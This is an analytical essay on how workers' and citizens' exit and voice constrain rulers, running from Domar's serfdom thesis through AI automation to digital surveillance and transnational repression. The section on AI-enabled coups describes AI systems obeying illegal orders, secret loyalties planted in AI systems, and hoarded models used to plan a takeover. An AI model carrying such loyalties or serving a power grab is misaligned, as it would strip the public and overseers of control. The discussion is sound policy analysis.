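People have generally done better when a ruler needed them. But someone who needs workers can also force them to stay. In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), the economist Evsey Domar argued that the temptation to do this is greatest where land is plentiful and people are scarce, which is also where workers should be most valuable.

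Suppose a peasant family can grow 100 sacks of grain a year on empty land that anyone may farm. A landowner who demands 40 sacks in rent will lose the family, because it can keep all 100 by moving. He can live off his estate without working only if the law forbids the family to leave. If all the land has owners, he doesn't need such a law, because a family with nowhere else to go will accept 60 sacks or even fewer. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can't all exist together, although any two of them can.

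His main example was Russia. Its conquests in the sixteenth century opened large areas to the south and east, and peasants moved there. The tsars paid their cavalrymen with estates, which were worth little without people to farm them. The government gradually restricted peasants' right to leave, and a law code abolished it in 1649. In the terms of the game, peasants had a credible exit threat, and the state depended on cavalrymen who depended on peasants. The state responded by taking away the option to leave, as East Germany did when it built the Berlin Wall.

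Domar recognized that landowners' wish to tie people down is not enough on its own, and that his theory did not explain when a government will help them do it. He cited western Europe, where the Black Death killed at least a third of the people in the fourteenth century and made labor scarce, but serfdom then declined instead of growing stronger. Hirschman noted that open land can lead either to a highly coercive society or to one with no permanent rulers at all. The historian Frederick Jackson Turner credited America's open frontier with making the country democratic.

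Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky explained these opposite results in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011). When workers are scarce, what they produce is worth more, so an employer gains more by forcing them to work. But scarce workers may also have better alternatives elsewhere, which makes them harder to hold. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Alexander Klein and Sheilagh Ogilvie tested this in *Was Domar Right?*, using records of 11,349 villages in 1757 Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic. Lords there demanded more forced labor where land was plentiful relative to people. All of these villages already had serfdom, so the study shows that scarce labor made serfdom harsher but does not show that it created serfdom.

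### When dependence helps people

Dependence on workers helps them only if keeping them by force is difficult or expensive. Competition between employers makes it harder. After the Black Death, English law tried to hold down wages and stop laborers from leaving, but a lord short of workers had good reason to take in another lord's runaways. After the Civil War, Southern US states limited this kind of competition by fining employers who hired workers away from others. Suresh Naidu found in *Recruitment Restrictions and Labor Markets* (2010) that Black sharecroppers moved less and Black laborers earned less where these fines were higher.

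Rulers also have more reason to treat people well when they need careful or inventive work from them. It is harder for an overseer to tell whether an engineer is doing her best than whether a man is digging. The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea argued in 1984 that punishment works well for tasks that mainly need effort, while rewards work better for those that need care. Still, the Soviet Union did get useful aircraft designs from imprisoned engineers.

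People also need a way to keep their gains after others stop depending on them. English laborers' wages rose after the plague but fell in the sixteenth century, when the population grew and landowners could easily replace workers, who had no vote to defend themselves. Norwegians could already vote when their country found oil, so they could use elections to decide who would benefit.

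## What happens to exit and voice if AI does most of the work?

A ruler who can pay for an army with oil still needs soldiers and oil workers. Iran's oil workers helped bring down the Shah by going on strike. A ruler with machines that could pump the oil, guard the palace and collect the taxes would have much less to fear from people leaving or stopping work. In 2025, three groups of writers argued that AI might put governments and companies in that position.

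### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and markets serve ordinary people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but mainly because these institutions cannot run without people. A state that needs skilled workers builds schools, and one that needs a willing army has reason to extend political rights. People tend to overlook this second kind of influence because it has existed in every society so far.

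Customers' power to put pressure on companies also depends largely on wages. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income pays for labor. Businesses therefore mostly make things for people who earned their money by working. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, wages fall and former workers have less to spend. People with no money can't put pressure on a company by buying from its competitors instead.

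People could lose their influence without anyone planning it. A firm that keeps its human staff loses business to one that replaces them with AI, and a state that keeps human administrators may fall behind its rivals. People might use politics to protect their jobs, but the companies that profit from replacing them can spend some of that profit on lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues fear that losing influence in each area will make it harder to regain in the others, until nobody can reverse the loss. In the milder outcome they describe, people live comfortably but decide very little. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich.

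Voice would also carry less information. If AI systems draft the laws and run the agencies that apply them, a woman who is refused a permit may find that nobody, including the minister, can explain the decision. She could complain about the refusal but not identify what went wrong.

### Income without taxpayers

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI with oil. Both take a lot of capital to develop, a few companies and states control them, and whoever controls them can earn money without relying on the public. Rulers with oil often neglect schools because educated citizens add little to their revenue. The "intelligence curse" is the same loss of incentive to invest in citizens in a country that gets its income from AI.

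One proposed sign that governments are coming to depend less on their people's work is a rise in the share of revenue they get from taxing companies. In 2022, the average government in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, got 11.5 percent of its revenue this way. Norway gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75 percent. If other governments come to rely on AI companies as heavily as these two rely on oil, they will have less reason to care whether their people can earn a living.

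AI could be worse than oil in two respects. It does not run out, whereas the prospect of oil running out gives even the Saudi monarchy a reason to develop other industries and the people to work in them. AI could also replace the soldiers and officials whom rulers with oil still have to hire.

### Soldiers and officials who cannot refuse

Wolfgang Kapp's government lasted four days in 1920 because civil servants and the central bank would not work for it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI able to fight and administer would remove that need.

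AI could help one person or a small group seize power in at least three ways. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal. Someone at an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, which would remain after an army or a ministry adopted them. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover while everyone else had only weaker ones.

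Developers could build military AI to refuse unlawful orders, and it might refuse more reliably than a frightened conscript. But a human army contains thousands of people who each decide whether to shoot, and a ruler can't be sure beforehand how many will. If the same software controls every drone, they may all obey or all refuse, and whoever configured the software decides which. Automation can also remove a warning to others. When an official resigns because he won't seize a farm, his colleagues and perhaps the newspapers learn that something is wrong, which they might not if a machine carried out the order.

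A coup of this kind would be fast and would put particular people in charge. Gradual disempowerment could leave even presidents and chief executives with little real control, because they would depend on AI systems for advice they could not check.

### The engineer after automation

Clark and colleagues' game can show how these changes would affect the engineer whose government held back because it needed her and knew she could leave. This report's application of the game to AI is new, and its numbers are invented.

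At first, the value to the government of keeping the engineer, L, is 1.5. Say that 0.9 of this comes from her work and the taxes on it, and 0.6 from her vote and support. If AI takes over her work, L falls to 0.6. Her exit value, E, is 0.3 at first because companies abroad would hire her. If those companies also use AI, E might fall to −0.1. The benefit the government could take is still worth 1.

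| Situation | L | E | What happens | Engineer gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1.5 | 0.3 | The government takes nothing | 1 | 1.5 |
| Only her own country automates | 0.6 | 0.3 | It takes the benefit and she leaves | 0.3 | 1 |
| Only other countries automate | 1.5 | −0.1 | It takes the benefit and she stays silently | 0 | 2.5 |
| All countries automate | 0.6 | −0.1 | It takes the benefit and she stays silently | 0 | 1.6 |

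Either change is enough to end the government's restraint. She can at least start again abroad in the second row, but not in the last, where her silence might look like contentment to an outsider.

Drago and Laine expect countries to admit fewer immigrants after automation, since the main economic reason for admitting them is the work they do. But countries also admit refugees and relatives of residents, so the value of exit, E, would not fall equally for everyone. Some countries might also still admit a retired couple with savings for the money they would bring.

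The engineer's treatment may worsen suddenly even if automation is gradual. Her treatment stays the same while L falls from 1.5 to 1.1, but once L drops below 1, the government takes the whole benefit. L could become negative if she costs the government more in health care and pensions than she brings in. At −0.2, the government would have 0.8 if she stayed and 1 if she left, so it would prefer that she leave, but she would have nowhere better to live.

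In Gehlbach's game, where leaders can take any share, the decline is smoother but ends the same way. In the earlier example, organizing used up 0.25 but still left members better off. Suppose AI lowers the members' exit value from 0.3 to 0.1 and raises the leaders' from 0.1 to 0.6, because leaders would hardly need them. That leaves only 0.3 to bargain over. The members' half, 0.15, is less than the 0.25 that organizing would use up, so they stay unorganized and accept 0.1.

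### Strikes and the owners of AI

People who can't leave may still be able to strike. Earlier, the government gave way to the engineer and her colleagues because it would have lost 1.3 from their strike. If machines keep most of the system running, it might lose only 0.3 from the same strike. It would then keep the benefit and wait for the strikers to give up. A resignation also loses its force, because an employer with an AI substitute does not have to find another engineer.

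Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful industries have sometimes had trouble hiring able people, who preferred on grounds of conscience to work elsewhere. With AI, they suggest, tobacco companies or arms dealers could get all the competent staff they wanted.

The people who own AI would gain leverage as others lost it. If a government got a third of its revenue from three AI companies, it would think carefully before raising their taxes, just as a Swedish government doesn't need to hear from the Wallenbergs to consider their interests. The companies would also find it easy to leave, at least on paper. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, point out that the companies can transfer their digital assets to affiliates in tax havens. A company can't move a data center it has already built, but it can build the next one somewhere else.

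Even the owners of AI companies might lose their position. A government that wants to seize an AI company today must worry that the company's engineers will resign, as nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. If AI could run the company without them, the government would have less to lose by seizing it.

### How much work AI could do by late 2026

All of this depends on AI replacing people. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professional a client had paid. The best agent did so on 2.5 percent of the projects. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent.

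The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent of that standard, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. The models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble telling which findings mattered. Freelance projects, unlike most jobs, come with a clear brief and an end date, and two of the models did match a contractor at analyzing a data center.

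The effect on employment is less clear. In an August 2026 study whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. A Statistics Canada study, reported by the news site Head Topics in November, found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. Young Canadians were also finding fewer jobs in occupations that AI hardly affects, which suggests another cause. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, adds that unemployment among recent American graduates rose above that of other workers in late 2018, four years before ChatGPT.

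The American gap matches what Drago and Laine predicted for the first stage of automation. They expected companies to stop hiring beginners before dismissing anyone, because a hiring freeze causes less trouble than layoffs, and then to replace more senior people as AI improved. A freeze may weaken exit even if nobody loses a job, because an employee can credibly threaten to leave only if another company is hiring.

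Governments still depended on human work at the end of 2026. Taxes on labor remained their largest source of revenue, and these tests of office work are weak evidence of how soon AI could replace a police force. But the jump from 2.5 to 41.3 percent took just over a year, so the employment figures of 2026 are a poor basis for predicting those of 2030.

### Replacing most work or nearly all of it

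Partial automation may give some people more leverage. Suppose AI takes over nine-tenths of a nurse's tasks, so that each nurse can care for ten times as many patients. If demand for care doubles, hospitals need only a fifth as many nurses, and the other four-fifths lose their jobs and their leverage. But if one of the remaining nurses strikes, ten times as many patients go without care as before, so hospitals have more reason to keep her happy.

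Wages could be similarly misleading. Kulveit and colleagues, like Drago and Laine, draw on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages can rise for some time as AI makes people more productive, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. Workers who watched only their pay might see no reason to worry until they had little bargaining power left.

Korinek and Lee Lockwood, whose work Irwin and colleagues summarize, distinguish two stages. In the first, workers receive a much smaller share of income, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Governments could then tax consumption to replace lost income tax, and would still have a reason to keep people able to spend. In the second, AI systems produce and use most resources, and a government could raise money without relying on workers or shoppers. Irwin and colleagues set the second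 stage aside because it occurs only in the most extreme forecasts.

Forecasts of how AI will affect jobs and wages vary widely. According to *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected American unemployment of only 6 percent in 2030 even if AI advanced rapidly. Their estimates of the share of adults working or looking for work in 2050 ranged from about 45 to 65 percent. They disagreed more about AI's effect on the economy than about how capable it would become. Drago and Laine quote the researcher Matthew Barnett, who estimates a roughly one in three chance that by 2045 wages will fall below what a person needs to live on.

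The first stage alone could be hard on workers. In Britain, from about 1790 to 1830, early in the industrial revolution, output per worker rose quickly while real wages stagnated. But factories still needed workers, and those workers' descendants later formed unions and won the vote. In the second stage, people would have to win such concessions from governments and companies that did not need them.

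### Votes without work

A vote does not depend on what the voter produces. Retired people do little paid work, but elected governments are usually afraid to cut their pensions. In the engineer's case, 0.6 of her value to the government came from her vote and support. Before a close election these might be worth 1.2, so L would stay above 1 even if her work were worth nothing.

Elected politicians would have good reason to fear mass unemployment. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* cites estimates that when American unemployment rises by 1 percentage point, the president's party loses about 1 point of the vote. A rise of 2 points before the 2028 election could therefore lower the Republican vote by about 2 points, which would have been enough to defeat Donald Trump in 2024. People's votes also depend on what happens to their neighbors and children, so anger could spread well beyond those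 who had lost jobs. These estimates come from ordinary recessions, in which nearly everyone does badly. According to the essay, voters would probably be angrier if they lost their jobs during a boom that made others rich, but nothing on that scale has happened in modern America.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections may continue but doubt that they will decide much, because politicians will rely on AI for advice and for drafting laws. That argument is weak on its own, since ministers already rely on officials who know more than they do, and voters can still remove the ministers. A stronger argument is that elections restrain a government only if it leaves office when it loses. Nicolás Maduro had to keep his generals satisfied to stay in power after he lost the 2024 election, but a president with an army of obedient machines would not need the generals' support.

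Oil-rich democracies are the best evidence that voters can keep control of a government that does not need their taxes. Wiens and colleagues found that oil did not appreciably affect whether democracies survived. A 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, cited by Drago and Laine, found that oil discoveries tended to make countries less democratic unless they were already fairly democratic. This is encouraging for countries that have strong institutions before AI does most of the work. But Norway's government still taxes its people heavily and employs them as soldiers, judges and tax inspectors. Oil has removed some of its need for their money and almost none of its need for their cooperation, so Norway's history can't show what would happen if the government needed neither.

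Some autocrats have also been generous with oil money. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year, and each had had a single ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. These figures are hard to reconcile with Irwin and colleagues' claim that most people in Oman live in abject poverty because of the resource curse.

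The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which pushed Oman's sultan to share the money. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would work on an autocrat with advanced AI, because he could detect a revolt early, put it down with drones, and stop sharing the money once the danger had passed. This part of their argument depends as much on surveillance and weapons as on jobs.

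### Living on capital

If machines do the work, people could live on income from owning them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, finds the paper's economic argument "unconvincing as stated". The critic thinks a convincing version of the story needs either AI systems that don't do what their owners want or a few people who gain power over everyone else. If neither happens, people could share in the growth by having AI invest their savings.

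A shareholder has some protection that a former worker lacks, because she can move her money abroad. Montesquieu thought that merchants who could do this had made princes more careful. But when she sells her shares in a data center, someone else buys them, the data center stays where it is, and the company keeps paying tax. The government loses little unless so many shareholders sell that the company finds it harder to raise money. The people who decide where to build the next data center have more leverage than she does.

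Capital income also depends on the state, which enforces property rights. That is true today, but a worker who loses her savings to a corrupt government can still earn wages, while someone who lives entirely on dividends can't. Many people also own hardly any shares. Drago and Laine don't expect governments to reduce this inequality by choice. They cite the historian Walter Scheidel, who concluded that large reductions in inequality have come from mass war, revolution, state collapse and plagues.

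A government could instead tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would keep people fed and, in the meantime, let unhappy employees quit. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend on the government more than it depended on them. The researchers call this shifting the burden, because it makes up for lost wages by relying on a state that has itself become less dependent on the public.

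### Work that people want from people

Some economists expect plenty of human work to remain. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes two groups of optimists. One thinks AI is unlikely to replace most workers entirely, and the other thinks that even if AI takes over today's jobs, rapid growth will create new ones. At a Harvard conference that Covit covers in *Work in the Age of AI*, the economist Daron Acemoglu argued that companies could choose to build AI that expands what workers can do. Covit adds that care work will probably still need people, because AI lacks empathy.

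Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, so people could move to more complex ones, but AI may learn the new tasks as quickly as people do. Drago and Laine add that even if parents always prefer a human teacher, a government that doesn't need educated workers will have no reason to pay for schools.

Their reply about teachers assumes its conclusion. In a working democracy, a government funds schools because voters, including parents, want them, whatever the effect on tax revenue. But the example does show that work only people can do protects them only if someone with power wants it done. A nurse who looks after an old man has leverage over his family, and over a government that needs the family's votes. If the government doesn't care what happens to him, her strike won't change what it does.

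### When generosity is cheap

AI might also make a country so rich that looking after everyone costs very little. If output grew tenfold, a government could give everyone today's average income using a tenth of that output. The game partly supports this idea. Suppose that in a richer country, what the government could take from the engineer is worth only 0.5 to it instead of 1. Her vote and support are worth 0.6, which is more than it would gain by taking from her, so the government depends on her again and leaves her alone.

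But this works only if the engineer can leave. If E is −0.1, the government takes the benefit and still keeps her, for a total of 1.1, more than the 0.6 it would have by leaving her alone. Abundance would make it easier for a willing ruler to be generous, but it would not give her any way to insist on it.

Drago and Laine also doubt that rich governments would feel they had anything to spare. Rivalry between states has grown in recent years even though the world has never been richer, and a government that fears its neighbor may always prefer more computers to more generous pensions. Wealth also doesn't make it less risky for rulers to grant political rights, since a ruler who would lose office in a free election has the same reason to prevent one however much the economy grows.

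### Whether people would resist in time

People may resist before AI makes them unnecessary. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes the gradual disempowerment argument for describing a society that slides toward disaster without serious opposition. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, each loss of influence leads to another, but in real societies harm also provokes strikes, new parties and changes in the law. Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI could set off major conflict before the technology arrives. Early conflict would help, because employers and governments would still need the people who were protesting.

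There has been little sign of a backlash against AI so far. When Fox News asked Americans in spring 2026 to name the country's most important issue, at most 1 percent named AI, according to *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*. The essay predicts a real backlash only once unemployment has risen by at least 2 percentage points and people blame AI for the rise, though it describes that threshold as a guess.

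In *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, Park and Tegmark (2023) attribute the delay in resisting AI to a split between people it has already replaced and those it will replace later. In 2022, many digital artists thought the threat was exaggerated, but within a year image generators had improved enough to take away much of their income. People in safer jobs saw no reason to help them.

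Park and Tegmark model a series of battles between a movement that wants to restrict AI to helping workers and one that wants no such limits. A movement that splits into more parts brings less strength to each battle. Suppose the second movement is twice as strong as the first and has two parts. The first then has about a 33 percent chance of winning overall if it is united, 20 percent if it splits into two parts, and about 6 percent if it splits into four. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not a forecast, but they illustrate why it would matter whether programmers supported artists.

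People who have lost their jobs to AI have the strongest reason to protest and the least power to make anyone listen. The programmers, nurses and soldiers whom employers and governments still need could exert much more pressure, but they have less reason to risk their jobs while those jobs seem safe.

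## What does pervasive monitoring do to protest and emigration?

The programmers, nurses and soldiers whom governments and employers still need would have to find one another before they could protest together. Most would use their phones, and anyone who can read their messages or follow their movements may be able to stop them before they protest.

Monitoring can affect exit and voice in four ways. It can make protest more dangerous for each participant, keep protesters from coming together at all, stop people from leaving, and show rulers what people think without anyone having to complain. A government might then know more about its people's views than it could learn from any petition, and its people might still have no way to make it act.

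### Punishing protesters and keeping them apart

Protesters in Moscow used to be fairly safe once they got home. In 2023 Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that facial recognition cameras had helped the police find and arrest hundreds of protesters. After the invasion of Ukraine, the police also used the cameras to detain known activists in the metro before they could protest.

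Governments can use stored records to punish people for using their voice long after they have done so. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) recounts how Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office in 2004 and gave officials a searchable list of them. The earnings of people on the list then fell by about 5 percent, and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points.

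A government may prefer to let people complain as long as they do it separately. In 2013 the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts published a study of millions of Chinese social media posts, collected before censors could remove them. The censors often left harsh criticism of officials alone but deleted posts about events that might draw crowds, including posts that supported the government. This let the government learn from people's complaints while avoiding much of the pressure they could exert together.

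Officials do respond to pressure when it reaches them. In an experiment published in 2016, Pan, Jidong Chen and Yiqing Xu sent Chinese county governments online requests for help from a poor resident, and about a third replied. When the request described the same needs but added that the writer and others might take collective action, the reply rate was 8 to 10 percentage points higher.

Digital controls can also keep people from reaching a protest. In June 2022, people who could not withdraw their savings from several rural banks planned to demonstrate in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province. Their pandemic health codes turned red, which barred them from trains and public buildings, although they had no known contact with the virus. An official inquiry found that local officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors.

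### Hidden discontent

In 1978 neither the CIA nor the KGB expected the Shah of Iran to fall. His overthrow surprised even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution. Timur Kuran attributes such surprises to the gap between what people think and what they dare to show. A woman who praises the Shah in public may be lying, but she can't tell how many of the others praising him are lying too. Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview that people dislike hiding their views and suffer personally for it. Many may therefore stop hiding them as soon as it seems safe.

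Among the five neighbors described earlier, Anna would march alone, Ben would join one person, Clara two, David three and Eva four, so all five would march. If Anna needed just one companion, nobody would march, although the neighbors would be almost as unhappy as before. An outsider could hardly predict whether they would protest or stay quiet.

Monitoring might let a government act before a protest grows. Suppose Anna will march alone, Ben will join once one person is marching, Clara once two are, David once three are, and Eva once four are. If the police detain Anna, nobody marches. If they detain only Clara, Anna and Ben march, but David and Eva stay home because too few others are marching. Detaining only Eva would achieve little, because the other four would still march. The police therefore gain most from knowing who would follow whom.

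They can also misjudge the effect of an arrest. Suppose Clara's arrest makes the others so angry that each needs one fewer companion to march. Ben then marches with Anna, David joins the two of them, and Eva joins the three. People may not know how they would react to an arrest until it happens, so their phones may contain no record of how they would react.

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and nearly twice as many informers in a country of 16 million. On August 31, 1989, its head, Erich Mielke, asked his regional commanders whether another uprising like the one in June 1953 was about to break out. One assured him that it was not, because their job was to prevent it. Less than four weeks later, the Monday marches in Leipzig began to grow.

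### Does repression leave rulers in the dark?

On December 21, 1989, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu spoke to a crowd his officials had assembled in Bucharest to cheer him. People jeered, and he looked astonished. Four days later a firing squad shot him. The economist Ronald Wintrobe later described the "dictator's dilemma": the more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him what they think, and the more reason he has to feel insecure.

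Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, used a game-theoretic model to work out when this is true. In the model, repression makes people hide their discontent, but it also makes mobilizing the security forces cheaper for the ruler, because they are already on the payroll. A ruler who mobilizes them always survives. If he does not, he survives a challenge from his opponents only if he is popular.

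Suppose that 40 of 100 rulers are popular. Crowds cheer every popular ruler and, out of fear, some unpopular ones. Staying in power is worth 1 to a ruler, and his opponents challenge him if they think the chance that he is unpopular is more than 30 percent. The table shows what happens to the rulers who are cheered.

| Repression | Unpopular rulers whom crowds cheer | Chance that a cheered ruler is popular | Value of power minus the cost of mobilizing | Result |
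|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 6 of 60 | 87% | 0.1 | Opponents believe the cheers, so he is safe without mobilizing |
| Moderate | 30 of 60 | 57% | 0.5 | He does not mobilize, opponents challenge him, and he falls 43% of the time |
| Severe | 54 of 60 | 43% | 0.8 | He mobilizes and survives |

The moderately repressive ruler gambles because a 57 percent chance of keeping power is worth slightly more to him than the payoff of 0.5 he would have left after mobilizing. The severely repressive ruler learns the least from the cheers, but he can distrust them without giving up too much. In this game, repression can leave a ruler badly informed without making him less secure.

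A partly rigged election can help the ruler in the middle. Suppose he rigs it so that he always wins if popular and wins 57 percent of the time if not. After a win, there is a 70 percent chance that he is popular, just enough to deter his opponents. His chance of survival rises from 57 to about 82 percent. The published version, *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025), concludes that manipulating information this way can increase repression rather than replace it.

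Gehlbach and colleagues assume that a more repressive ruler always gets less information. Digital monitoring might weaken that link, because it can record what people say at home or search for alone. A severely repressive ruler who knew whether he was popular would have to mobilize in only 60 of the 100 cases. But people who know their phones are unsafe will be careful about what they say on them too. Xu points out that governments therefore have a reason to keep repression inconspicuous, so that people go on revealing their views.

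People may also resent digital surveillance less than informers. *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* (Xu, 2023) reports a survey experiment with college students in two regions of China, in which digital surveillance was less likely than in-person surveillance to undermine trust between people. In a 2021 study, Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch found that, long after reunification, people still trusted others less in parts of East Germany where the Stasi had had more informers.

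### What Chinese officials did with better information

Xu argues that a dictatorship that learns more about its people is more likely to use the knowledge to spend less on them than to serve them better. He divides a ruler's opponents into a few radicals, who would organize a protest, and many moderates, who would only join one. A ruler who can't tell them apart can keep the moderates at home by paying for welfare and public services. If he can identify the radicals, he can arrest them instead.

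Suppose a town has 10 radicals among 1,000 discontented people. Better services would cost $50 a person, or $50,000, and each arrest costs $2,000. If only one suspect in five is a radical, the police must arrest 50 people to catch all 10, at a cost of $100,000, so the ruler pays for the services. If the police can identify all 10 radicals and arrest no one else, the arrests cost only $20,000. The ruler switches to arrests once at least two in five suspects are radicals.

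Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police system that linked population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring, and later street cameras. Counties got the system at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had it with those in counties that didn't yet. After the first phase, completed in some areas by 2005, local spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose 4 to 12 percent more where the system was in place. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly there.

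The second phase added cameras in about 660 counties and city districts between 2008 and 2012. Authorities there then detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year in each county or district than authorities elsewhere. The average was only 0.13, so the number nearly doubled.

The shortfall in spending on services was about 60 percent larger than the rise in security spending, so Xu argues that money diverted from welfare to the police cannot fully explain it. The prisoner counts come from human rights groups and are certainly incomplete. By 2017 the counties with cameras no longer detained more people than the others. Xu suggests that these counties may already have arrested most of their dissidents, or that people had learned to hide.

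Facial recognition may also prevent unrest. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with the contracts of local security agencies. When unrest in an area was one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) higher, local agencies' purchases of facial recognition were about 0.2 standard deviations higher in the next quarter.

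Police buy facial recognition software where they expect trouble, so comparing places that have it with places that don't would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues instead used local rain, wind and thunder, which the police can't control but which affect whether people gather when protests are breaking out elsewhere in China. If favorable weather would otherwise add 20 incidents, their estimates imply that it would add about 15 where the police had one standard deviation more facial recognition, and about 10 where they had also bought many more cameras. Cameras without the software had no clear effect. Neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks, which makes it less likely that better governance in places with more technology explains the results.

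Areas that bought the software hired fewer police officers a year later and gave more of the new recruits desk jobs. This is a small step toward a ruler needing few people to carry out his orders. The companies that won the contracts wrote more software and became about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability, and fewer protests do not mean that people are less unhappy.

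### Language models as censors and police clerks

The Stasi employed about one person for every 180 East Germans and still could not listen to everyone. Language models could do much of that listening cheaply. Older censorship software searched for forbidden words, so people used puns and allusions instead. A language model can often interpret these.

In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for a language model that would find sensitive posts. The examples included complaints about rural poverty and about police officers who extort money from business owners. One quoted the old saying "when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter," which can hint that a regime will not last. Nobody has established who built the system. A month earlier, OpenAI had banned users who were working on a tool to report on protests in Western countries. The users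 said the tool was for the Chinese security services.

Democracies have also adopted such methods. That same month, Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to search the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. A student who expects this may stay away from any protest about Gaza, even a peaceful one unrelated to Hamas.

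Belli (2025), in *AI, Gig Workers, and the Erosion of Democracies*, argues that companies will sell governments data and tools unless the companies' workers object, so governments no longer need secret police to open letters. He thinks tech workers have become quieter because they fear for their jobs. If he is right, tech workers' loss of leverage makes it easier to monitor everyone else. These reports show what officials want to do with language models, but they don't measure how much protest the models prevent.

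### Closing the exits one person at a time

Police in China may intercept a blacklisted petitioner before she can leave for Beijing. A local official told Xu that the Golden Shield system automatically sends an alert when someone on the list buys a bus, train or plane ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned a user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who wanted help with a proposal for a similar system. It would have compared transport bookings with police records to track Uyghurs and other people classed as high-risk.

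East Germany built a wall to keep almost everyone in. A government with good databases can let tourists and business travelers go and stop only the people it wants to keep or punish. It can also find out who is desperate to leave without making exit visas painful to apply for.

In Saudi Arabia, a government app called Absher let men give or withdraw permission for their wives and daughters to travel, and could text a man when one of them used her passport. Since 2019, women over 21 have not legally needed permission. Russia's 2023 conscription law counts a summons as delivered once it has been in an online register for seven days, so a man can lose the right to leave the country without seeing it. Freedom House, an American organization that monitors political rights, reported in 2024 that at least 55 governments had restricted their critics' movement over the previous decade by banning them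 from traveling, withholding passports, refusing help at embassies or taking away citizenship.

These methods also work on people who have already left. Since September 2023, Belarusian embassies have not renewed passports, so an exile whose passport expires must either go home and risk arrest or live abroad without valid papers. Freedom House counted 1,219 physical attacks, kidnappings, unlawful deportations and similar acts against exiles between 2014 and 2024, committed by 48 governments in 103 countries. China was responsible for more than a fifth. The count leaves out hacking, online threats and pressure on relatives at home, which are probably much more common.

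Spyware on one exile's phone can expose many other people. In October 2018, the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab reported that Saudi Arabia had very probably infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a dissident in Montreal. He had been exchanging messages with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, whom Saudi agents murdered in Istanbul the day after the report appeared. Emigrants can weaken a government by sending home ideas and money, but they may send less if each message could endanger the recipient.

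Monitoring can also stop people from using exit to escape legitimate obligations, such as paying tax. Since 2017, tax authorities in more than 100 countries have automatically exchanged information about foreigners' bank accounts. In 2023 the EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, estimated that this had helped to cut offshore tax evasion by about two-thirds in a decade. The same exchange would also have made it harder for Montesquieu's merchants to hide money from a greedy prince.

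### When does monitoring remove a government's restraint?

The following example applies Clark and colleagues' game to surveillance, which they did not write about, and its numbers are invented. Even if cameras make protest far too dangerous for the engineer in their game, a government that needs her leaves her alone because she can still emigrate.

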